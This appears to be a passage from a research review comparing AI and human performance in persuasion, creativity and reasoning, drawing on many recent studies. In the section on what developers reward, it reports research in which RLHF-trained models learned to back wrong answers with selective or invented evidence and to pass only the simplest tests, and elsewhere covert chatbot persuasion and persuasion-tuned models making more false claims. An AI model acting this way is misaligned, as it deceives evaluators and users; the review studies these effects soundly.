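In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Some of this advantage probably comes from conversation, since models in the earlier study led by Hackenburg were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than when they wrote a single message.

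But conversations with chatbots can only persuade people who are willing to have them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used AI chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of whom replied. Even if everyone who replied had shifted by the full 12.9 points, the average shift among all the voters contacted would have been about 0.2 points.

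Tadepalli also argues that AI persuasion should have shown up in the election results. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising but did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and the AI was used to make advertisements rather than to talk with voters. The low reply rate is more informative because it concerns the kind of conversation in which models do best.

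The cost of reaching people also limits how much a campaign gains from a better persuader. With this cost included, persuading one voter costs an estimated $48 to $75 with a language model and about $100 with traditional methods, as Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. The saving is useful, but much smaller than the low price of running a chatbot might suggest.

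A chatbot that people already use would not have to win their attention before trying to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether such a chatbot could change political views in a study of 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

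Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. These points measure the share of people who would give a different answer to a two-option question, so they are not comparable with shifts on Hackenburg and colleagues' 0–100 scale. The two effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, and the larger one falls between small and medium by Cohen's convention.

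Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Their experiment had no human persuaders, so it doesn't show whether models are more persuasive than people. The chatbot could make covert arguments only when a user raised the topic, so the experiment also doesn't show that the arguments themselves are weak. A chatbot that brought up politics more often would have more chances to persuade, but its users would also be more likely to notice.

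## Where does the persuasive advantage come from?

Most of the persuasive advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. An AI persuader can answer almost at once with a long message full of facts. When researchers made it write short messages at a human pace, it did no better than champion debaters who had trained against it. There is less evidence that confident wording, personal data or empathy explains the advantage.

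### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. At the debaters' pace, a 294-word message would take almost nine minutes, more than half of a typical conversation.

The second experiment tried to close the gap from both sides. To make the people more persuasive, the researchers gave 43 returning debaters a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could argue with the AI and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the AI would have said at any point. After two four-hour sessions, they argued the same proposals again for the same prizes.

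After coaching, the debaters' messages grew by about a fifth, and they made 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, a rise of 54%. But they were only 1.0 point more persuasive than before, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may not have helped at all.

To handicap the AI, the researchers held back each reply for about 92 seconds and told the models to write short messages. Models follow such instructions loosely, so the researchers reset each model's target length every day:

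target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

E is the intended average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations finished. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 66 over the first 40% of conversations, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 66) / 0.6 = 41 words.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Compared with unlimited AI (pp) |
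|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | about 3 | −6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | about 5 | −4.1 |
| AI with the limit | 55 | 92 | about 12 | −4.2 |
| AI without the limit | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |

With the limit, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's speed matters because it leaves room for more facts. They attribute persuasion to claim density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across 13 conditions with human and AI persuaders, differences in claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness (R² = 0.89). The researchers measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling adds the same number of points. The AI's results with and without the limit suggest that this is about 2.6 points.

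Claim density also predicted which human persuaders did better, and it predicted persuasiveness better than word count did. Participants' ratings of their partners also fit this explanation. The limit lowered ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much people had learned by about 12 points out of 100, but lowered ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by only 6 or 7.

The evidence for the limit's effect is stronger than the evidence for the effect of claim density. Participants were randomly assigned to the slowed AI, so the limit must have caused the 4.2-point drop. But the limit changed length, delay and claims together, so any of these could have contributed. A participant who waits a minute and a half for each reply has time to get bored or think of objections. A prompt that demands brevity may also make a model argue worse, and *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative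 LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that such prompts can reduce persuasiveness.

The R² of 0.89 describes a correlation between 13 group averages, which can be strong even if claim density is a poor predictor of how a particular conversation will go. The groups also differed in talent, pay and preparation, any of which could raise both the number of claims and the persuasive effect.

The tie between the coached debaters and the slowed AI is hard to explain by claim density alone. The AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the debaters fewer than 5. If each doubling of claims adds 2.6 points, the debaters should have trailed by about 3.6 points. Either they chose better claims or they did something else that worked. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared people and AI at the same number of claims, people were 1.4 points more persuasive, though the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) includes zero.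 Without the slowed AI in the data, people were 0.9 points less persuasive, which could also be chance.

### Taking the facts away

A cleaner test would hold the AI's speed constant and vary only what it says. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) came close to this with 1,290 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory. They rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after GPT-4 tried to talk them out of it.

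Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version, and by about as much (11.6 points) when the researchers told GPT-4 to inform people and not to try to persuade them. When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. GPT-4 told far more stories and appealed more to empathy in that version, so these were poor substitutes for evidence.

In another version, GPT-4 was asked to keep its replies as short as possible. This halved the length of its side of the conversation and cut the number of claims by a third, from 26 to 18, with no detectable loss of persuasive effect. The result is only weak evidence against the claim-density explanation. At 2.6 points per doubling, losing a third of the claims would reduce the effect by about 1.5 points, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points.

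These results show that facts matter, at least when the persuader is arguing against a conspiracy theory and most of the evidence supports its case. They don't show that 37 facts work better than 12. The experiment also had no human persuaders, though Costello and colleagues suggest that people might do as well if they could supply comparable evidence.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

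If information drives persuasion, whatever makes a model more persuasive should also make it state more facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested this on 76,977 people in the UK, using 19 models and 707 political issues. The table shows how much each change added to the shift in attitudes.

| Change | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
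| A later version of GPT-4o, with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, companies' own models | 0.6 |
| A prompt to give facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, can affect how persuasive the model is. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which draft reply would shift opinion most. When this model chose the replies, a small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

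The changes that increased persuasiveness most also tended to increase the number of claims. When prompted for facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Prompts based on well-known persuasion techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, were less persuasive than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training.

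In this study, each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. At that rate, the AI's 32 extra claims would have put it almost 10 points ahead of the coached debaters, more than twice its actual lead. Later claims therefore probably add less than early ones, as the logarithmic scale in the 2026 study also implies.

### The cost in accuracy

The same changes made models less accurate. Across the 2025 study, the researchers' automated fact-checker rated 81% of claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the prompt asked for facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other prompts. The newer version's share of accurate claims was also about 13 percentage points lower than that of the older, less persuasive version.

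The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would shift attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. It would make 22 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and about 30% of them would be inaccurate, up from 16%. That is between six and seven false or misleading claims per conversation, compared with about one.

False claims don't seem to be what makes models persuasive. In one condition, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. This test is weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. There is better evidence from an analysis that controlled for the total number of claims, which found that more inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion. When a model has to state many facts, it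 probably runs out of accurate ones and adds inaccurate ones.

False claims don't seem to make persuaders less effective either. In the 2026 experiments, counting only accurate claims lowered R² from 0.89 to 0.75, so inaccurate claims appear to add to the effect. That difference is uncertain with only 13 conditions, but participants' ratings support the same conclusion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners did little to enforce accuracy. It depends on the developer and the prompt, since some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

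### Rival explanations

Language models often sound sure of themselves, and Liu and colleagues found some evidence that this helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their quiz. Claude used more "maximizers", such as "completely" and "totally", than people did, and quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used them. The researchers multiplied these two relationships together and attributed about 1.5 points of Claude's roughly 8-point lead to maximizers. Claude also wrote 70 words per question, compared with 14 for people. Using the same method, the researchers attributed 4.8 points to this difference, but the interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9, so the extra length may not have helped.

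The wording in the quiz wasn't randomly assigned, so maximizers may only be correlated with whatever persuaded people. DeepSeek v3 used more of them than Claude did but was less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the AI used fewer maximizers than people did, and accounting for confident and cautious language did not reduce its lead. Confidence may have helped one model in the quiz, but it can't explain why newer models beat the debaters.

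There is less evidence that personal data makes models more persuasive, though it has attracted more public worry. The 0.4-point gain in the table combines three methods, including training on participants' age, politics and stated reasons, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The debates run by Salvi and colleagues did not establish that personal data helped GPT-4 either. The question is still open, because *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites research in which messages tailored to personality were more persuasive than generic ones. A chatbot without personal data can still respond to what a person has just said, which may be most of the tailoring needed.

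Empathy seems unlikely to be the cause, even though participants in the donation experiment rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers. People who have just been persuaded may rate everything about their partner more highly. *Sensed but Not Told* summarizes experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality altered trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations. In 71% of the human conversations in the first two 2026 experiments, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the other human conversations, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

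An AI's patience doesn't seem to explain much of its advantage. The slowed AI was much less persuasive than the unlimited one, even though its conversations were about as long (6.4 exchanges on average, compared with 6.5). The human persuaders also didn't get worse as they held more conversations. In a second experiment by Costello and colleagues, a single message written for the individual achieved about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation, so most of that effect didn't depend on patience.

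Finally, people might defer to a machine because they think it is neutral or well informed. If so, telling them that they are talking to one should make a difference:

- *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. Some labels credited an AI and some a human expert, and other messages had no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no significant difference.
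- In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a chatbot shifted support for a policy by 13.1 points with an AI label and 12.6 without one. Almost everyone (97.8%) who saw the label remembered it.

Trust in AI helps a little. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments on conspiracy beliefs and found that belief fell by a further 2.1 points for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale. But it still fell by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust. Besides, nobody told participants in the 2026 experiments that they were talking to an AI.

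### Changing minds and getting people to act

Claim density may explain changes in attitudes better than changes in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website and give their name and email address. Conversations with the AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

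Across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the effect on attitudes was almost uncorrelated with the effect on petition signing (0.05). How much participants said they had learned was strongly correlated with changes in their support for the petition (0.87), but not with signing (−0.15). Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies.

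One reason may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from supporters who hadn't signed yet and didn't need more reasons to agree.

Even so, an AI's lead over people does not seem to disappear when the goal is action, since Claude outperformed professional canvassers at raising donations. Claude used facts there too, but they were about what a donation achieves rather than about the cause. Participants also rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques that the researchers asked about. The largest difference was on helping participants plan how to act (15 points out of 100), compared with 10 points for information about impact.

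The donation experiment didn't include a slowed version of Claude, so it can't show how much of that lead came from speed. We also can't tell from the petition experiments whether people would be better at getting signatures, because none of those experiments included human persuaders.

### Speed, breadth and skill

The AI's lead over the debaters therefore comes largely from having read more than any person and working much faster, which are advantages that models also have in many reasoning tasks. The evidence is strongest for speed, because taking away that advantage removed the lead. The speed advantage also depends on typing. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, and most people can speak several times faster, so a spoken contest might be much closer.

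The effect of broad knowledge is harder to isolate. At nearly the same message length, the slowed AI made more than twice as many claims per conversation as the coached debaters, which suggests that it had more facts available, but the extra claims didn't make it more persuasive than they were. Broad knowledge had little chance to matter in this experiment, because the debaters had chosen the ten proposals themselves and done about 16 hours of paid research. Costello and colleagues point out that even a well-informed human debunker knows only a small part of the evidence on all the conspiracy theories that people might bring up. An AI can respond to whichever theory a person raises. The AI's lead in the 2026 experiments was also somewhat larger among participants who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4), as one would expect if its advantage comes from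 supplying information.

Speed can't explain all of the AI's advantage, because even when slowed to the debaters' pace, it was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. The slowed AI shifted attitudes by about 9.7 points, compared with 4.7 for random laypeople in the first experiment. The comparison is rough because the AI was not slowed to the laypeople's pace, but it suggests that only about half of the AI's lead over laypeople comes from writing more and faster than a debater can. The rest may come from knowing more, or from choosing and explaining its arguments better.

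## What explains the difference between the reasoning results and the soft-skill results?

The difference depends mostly on whether there is a reliable way to check an answer. With a strict check, developers can reward a model for correct answers and the model can discard wrong ones, but nobody has such a check for stories. Weak human baselines, biased judges and hurried human competitors help explain particular results, but not the overall pattern.

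### What needs explaining

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a 4.6-point lead over champion debaters have no common unit, so it is hard to say how much larger one advantage is than the other. Trends are easier to compare, because each trend compares results on a task only with earlier results on the same task.

On reasoning tasks with checkable answers, newer models have overtaken most of the people researchers tested them against, often within a year. In persuasion, models were once roughly on par with ordinary people and now clearly outperform champion debaters, but most of the persuasive effect fades within months. In creativity, newer models do not reliably score higher on word tests, and whether models or people do better depends on the task. Models did better at proposing products, but trained writers preferred human fiction to fiction from prompted models.

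A good explanation should also cover some results that don't fit the divide between reasoning and soft skills. Models did badly on METR's judgement tasks, which are reasoning tasks without an automatic check. And after researchers trained GPT-4o on an author's complete works, trained writers judged its imitations closer to the author's style than imitations by humans.

### Different yardsticks

If measurement explained the whole difference, it would disappear once researchers used the same scale and equally good human participants. The choice of unit can make comparisons misleading. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests with answer keys. The models averaged 78% on each of two tests, while people averaged 52% on the first and 60% on the second. The models' lead on the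 first test was 1.4 times as large as on the second in percentage points (26 against 18), but 2.6 times as large as an effect size (d = 4.1 against 1.5), mainly because people's scores were about half as spread out on the first test.

Changing the human comparison group can reverse a lead, while changing the units can only alter its size. In the meta-analysis by Holzner and colleagues, AI was more creative than laypeople but less creative than academic participants, although the tasks also differed. Weak baselines are therefore a serious problem for the creativity and early persuasion results.

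Measurement problems do much less to explain the reasoning results. Ceilings on exam scores make the models' leads look smaller than they are, so the difference between reasoning and soft skills would probably look larger without them. Measurement problems also don't explain why scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply within months while scores on the divergent association task have hardly risen with newer models.

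### What developers reward

If training is the cause, models should improve fastest on tasks where developers can reward correct answers, and they should get better at winning approval on tasks where developers can reward only approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the second prediction in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual form of preference training.

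The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They knew the right answers but did not use them as the reward. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

After the training, people's approval rate rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for answers and 14 points for programs, but the models were barely more correct. Wrong answers had become more convincing, and with one version of the reward, people accepted 65.1% of them, up from 41.0%. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

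In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward came from automatic tests, not from a person or a model of human preferences. Because people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest of each problem's tests, of which there were 34 on average. The model learned to pass those two without writing many more correct programs. An automatic check can thus be as easy to fool as a hurried person, and training in mathematics and programming benefits from checks that wrong answers rarely pass.

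The models in that experiment are old and small, and people with more time would have caught more errors. But the result fits what has happened since. Models have improved greatly at proofs, where a Lean checker rejects any invalid step, and much less at work that a person has to judge.

Later stages of training also make a model's answers more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using Olmo 3, a small model whose developers released copies from each stage of training. They had each copy answer the same prompts 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained, averaged over 15 tasks.

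| Training after pretraining | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning examples, then preferences, then checked answers | 38% |
| Broader examples, then preferences, then checked answers | 34% |
| Checked answers only | 93% |

On story prompts, the base model produced the equivalent of about 6.9 different stories in 16 attempts, while the two fully trained versions produced about 2.6. A judge model still preferred the fully trained versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The version trained only on checked answers kept its variety, but its stories won only about half of the comparisons because its training had not rewarded better stories.

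Other kinds of training also contribute to this sameness. Training on the reasoning examples, which came from just two other models, removed 62% of the diversity before preference training began. Training on checked answers can also narrow a model's output. In one version, it removed 37% of the base model's diversity on school mathematics problems.

Some of the lost variety also had no value, because it came from the many different mistakes a base model makes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one programming test and 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

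Similar outputs are less of a problem in mathematics, where every correct solution ends in the same answer, than in a collection of stories. The same training can therefore improve a model's reasoning and make its ideas more repetitive. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reports that earlier research also found this trade-off, and adds that models do not always write in a typical way.

Training explains the persuasion results less well. The models out-persuaded champion debaters even though developers mostly train models to give helpful answers, not to change minds. Training does have some influence, since two versions of GPT-4o with different post-training differed considerably in persuasiveness. It may make models more persuasive because raters tend to reward informative answers, and information seems to be what persuades people.

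### Is real novelty out of reach?

Another explanation is that language models are built in a way that rules out real novelty. McBride (2026) argues for this in *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper in the journal *Strategy Science*:

1. A model learns common patterns in its training text better than rare ones.
2. When it writes, it therefore gives the highest probability to ideas that people have often expressed.
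3. The usual methods of choosing each word mostly ignore the unlikely options.
4. A breakthrough contradicts what most of the text says, so the model will almost never produce it.

On this view, summarizing is easy for a model, while deduction and causal reasoning are hard. True ideas that contradict several accepted beliefs at once are the hardest to produce. *Mean Articulation Machines* cites special relativity and the first iPhone, which had no physical keyboard, stylus or removable battery when experts thought a phone needed them. It claims that a model trained on the text of 2006 would have proposed a better BlackBerry, and concludes that models with the current architecture "will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs".

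Its evidence includes a 2023 experiment with a simple cipher. Models could handle text with each letter shifted 13 places along the alphabet, which is common online, but failed with shifts of 2 or 8 places. The altered riddles and shuffled alphabets produced similar failures in other models.

The paper came out in March 2026, and later results contradict many of its claims about reasoning. It describes models as unreliable on unfamiliar proofs and 20% to 30% behind people on tests of deduction. Later that year, models scored full marks at the olympiad, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

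Someone who agrees with McBride could reply that the proof overturned nothing, because most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. That is a fair point about the hardest category. The counterexamples that AI has found come closer to overturning something, since they can show that a conjecture people believed is false. None of them is comparable to relativity, but by the paper's own account no benchmark measures novelty of that kind, so the word "never" is hard to justify.

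The argument also doesn't justify the step from "unlikely" to "impossible". An idea with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in any one attempt has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 independent attempts. If a check can identify the attempt that contains the idea, developers can reward that attempt in training so that the idea is no longer rare. *Mean Articulation Machines* considers telling a model to reject an accepted theory, and objects that nobody would know which theory to reject. In mathematics, a proof checker can settle whether a surprising claim is true, but a company choosing a strategy has no similar check and may wait years to find out whether an unusual idea was good.

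The Olmo 3 results are further evidence that the architecture isn't the cause. The base model wrote much more varied stories than the later versions, which have the same architecture. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites research in which base models also did better than their further-trained versions at tasks that call for unpredictable output, including creative writing. The same network can also write both proofs and stories, so its architecture alone can't explain why it does better at one than the other.

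The paper is right about models' default behavior. The models kept proposing desk organizers, and in Epoch AI's research tasks they reused existing ideas. This tendency is a weakness wherever nobody can easily tell a good unusual idea from a bad one.

### Do judges reward length and polish?

If judges' tastes explain the soft-skill results, changing a text's length or polish should change its ratings even when its substance is no better. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers compared the drafts in pairs. The lawyers picked the draft meant to be better 66.9% of the time, but that draft was also longer in 99.3% of pairs.

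The researchers then had Claude produce new versions of the worse drafts that were longer than the better ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of the pairs again. Their preference for the better draft fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. To separate the two influences, let L be the advantage that comes from being longer and Q the advantage from everything else:

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 0.133, so Q = 0.070. Length therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the better draft's original advantage, though the margin of error is wide (43.5% to 94.2%). Yang and colleagues caution that the longer drafts may have contained more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were partly right to prefer them.

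*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines human preference data in which the chosen replies averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. Length seems to matter much less in everyday comparisons of AI replies like these, but most pairs were similar in length, so it had little chance to affect the choice. Comparing a chatbot's 300 words with a person's 50 is more like the lawyers' test.

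Models that stand in for human judges can have stronger biases than the people they imitate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested such models on features including length, heavy structure, jargon and vagueness. The models chose the more structured reply 89.5% of the time and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of all comparisons. On average, these features correlated at 0.36 with the models' preferences but −0.12 with people's, so people slightly disliked them overall. Some of the typical style of AI prose may therefore come from imperfect models of human taste.

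Correcting these models is difficult. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that training them not to favour long answers can make them prefer short wrong answers to correct ones. The bias also varies between models. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), GPT-4o mini favoured longer replies by 11.3 points more than people did, while a small Qwen model favoured them by 1.9 points less. The judge that preferred Olmo 3's later stories was GPT-4.1 mini, so a similar bias could have inflated the 97% figure.

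People's ratings are noisy as well as biased. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical replies received ratings across the entire scale. Random noise spreads out the scores without favouring models or people, which makes effect sizes smaller. This may be one reason models' leads in soft skills look modest next to their leads on tests with an answer key.

Judges' tastes could explain why general readers liked AI prose, which they mostly praised for its flow and clarity. But they do not explain the models' lead at proposing products, because rewriting the students' ideas in GPT-4's style hardly changed how many people wanted to buy the products. The persuasion experiments measured whether people changed their opinions or donated. If a long message changes someone's mind, its length is part of what makes the persuader effective, not a measurement error.

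### Emotional skill, measured both ways

Researchers have measured emotional skill with both answer keys and ratings, which makes it useful for studying how much the judges matter. The tests that Schlegel and colleagues used describe a situation and ask what the person probably feels or which response would be best. One question asks how an employee will feel when an unpleasant supervisor leaves, and the answer is relief. The answer keys came from experts or psychological theory.

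Across the five tests, the models averaged 81% and people 56%. The human scores came from the studies that introduced the tests, and most participants in those studies were undergraduates. Several of the tests are available online, so the models may have seen them in training. But the models also scored 86% on a test whose questions are under copyright and presumably harder to find. GPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests, which 467 people found about as difficult as the originals.

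A high score shows that a model knows what psychologists consider the right answer, but not that an upset person would feel better after talking to it. Wide reading should help a model learn those answers.

Ratings come closer to measuring that. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) combined 13 studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that raters considered the chatbots more empathetic than the professionals (standardized difference 0.87, interval 0.54 to 1.20). A later review by Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found a difference of 1.02, but from only four studies.

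Both estimates have serious weaknesses. Most raters were not the patients who had asked for help, and nearly all the studies in the larger review used unvalidated rating scales. Length also mattered in one study, where ChatGPT's full replies scored significantly higher for empathy than those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief replies did not.

In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) separated the effect of who wrote an answer from the effect of who readers were told wrote it. Each of 1,454 people read one answer to a medical question from an online forum. The researchers randomly chose whether the answer came from a doctor or ChatGPT, and which of the two they told the reader had written it. The table shows the average empathy ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

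| Real author | Readers told "chatbot" | Readers told "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Doctor | 2.33 | 2.58 |

ChatGPT's answers scored about one point higher under either label, while the "doctor" label added about 0.3 points. Readers' attitudes to AI therefore worked against the chatbot and can't explain its lead. The doctors may have scored lower partly because they were rushed. They were answering strangers' questions on a public forum, and trained assistants who did not know who wrote each answer judged the doctors' answers much more rushed than ChatGPT's (d = 1.82).

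AI's lead over people is much smaller when the human replies are better. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), people chose whether to get a sympathetic reply from a person or from GPT-4o. When undergraduate assistants wrote the human replies, people rated GPT-4o's replies 0.8 to 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale. The lead was only about 0.2 points when the human replies came from trained crisis responders or were chosen because earlier raters had found them especially empathetic.

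The same participants gave the AI higher ratings but still chose the human 57% to 62% of the time. They also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies, and they rated replies as more empathetic when more effort seemed to have gone into them. A long, detailed message usually means that someone spent time on it, and readers may respond to this sign even when they know a machine wrote the message in seconds.

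Knowing the source can remove the AI's advantage. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the responses were accurately labeled.

Models led on tests with answer keys as well as in ratings, so raters' preference for long, polished replies can't be the only reason they do well. But the size of their lead in ratings depends heavily on how much care the human writers took. Researchers have not yet shown whether models would also outscore therapists or other skilled people on the tests with answer keys.

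### Breadth, speed and human limits

Wide reading and speed help models in both reasoning and soft-skill tasks. They help a model predict neuroscience results, answer questions based on psychological theory, and fill a conversation with facts. When researchers slowed the AI persuader down, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Because these advantages apply to both groups of tasks, they can't explain the difference by themselves, but they help much more in some tasks than in others.

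In mathematics, a fast model can make thousands of attempts and keep only the one that passes the check. A persuader, however, has to present every extra claim to the other person. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, each doubling of the number of claims added about 2.6 points. If that rate continued, doubling the AI's effect from 12.9 to 25.8 points would take five more doublings, from 37 claims to about 1,200 in a 14-minute conversation, which is more than anyone could read. In creative work, a fast model can produce more ideas, but somebody still has to find the good ones.

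People's limited time and effort also explain some results, such as those of the rushed doctors and perhaps those of the participants in creativity studies who earned the same fee however good their ideas were. If these limits were the main cause, people with more time, skill and motivation should catch up. They nearly did on rated empathy, but in persuasion, champion debaters with three weeks' notice still trailed the AI, and fatigue doesn't seem to be the reason. Lack of time is also a poor explanation in mathematics, because mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859.

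### Which explanations fit which results

| Explanation | Reasoning | Persuasion | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units and weak baselines | Explain little | Explain some early results | Explain much of the disagreement between studies |
| Training signal | Explains most of the rapid progress | Explains some differences between models | Explains much of the sameness and perhaps the slow progress |
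| Judges' tastes | Irrelevant where a program checks the answer | Not a measurement error when opinions or donations change | Explain some preferences for AI prose, but not for AI products |
| Breadth and speed | Help greatly when combined with a check | Explain much of the lead | Help with factual links and long lists |
| Human time and effort | Explain little in mathematics | Explain some of the lead over laypeople | May explain some leads on short tests |

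The explanation based on strict checks also fits the exceptions. METR's judgement tasks had no automatic check to train against. Imitating an author is a creative task, but the author's books give the model a specific target, so imitation is easier to train for than writing a good story in general.

A strict check makes rapid progress possible but does not guarantee it. In *Slay the Spire*, the software checks whether the player has won, yet top human players were still far ahead of language models at the highest difficulty in October 2026. Developers also have to train the model on the task or something similar, and the model has to succeed often enough for its successes to be worth rewarding. If this explanation is right, people should lose their lead in that game well before they lose it in fiction or in choosing research questions.
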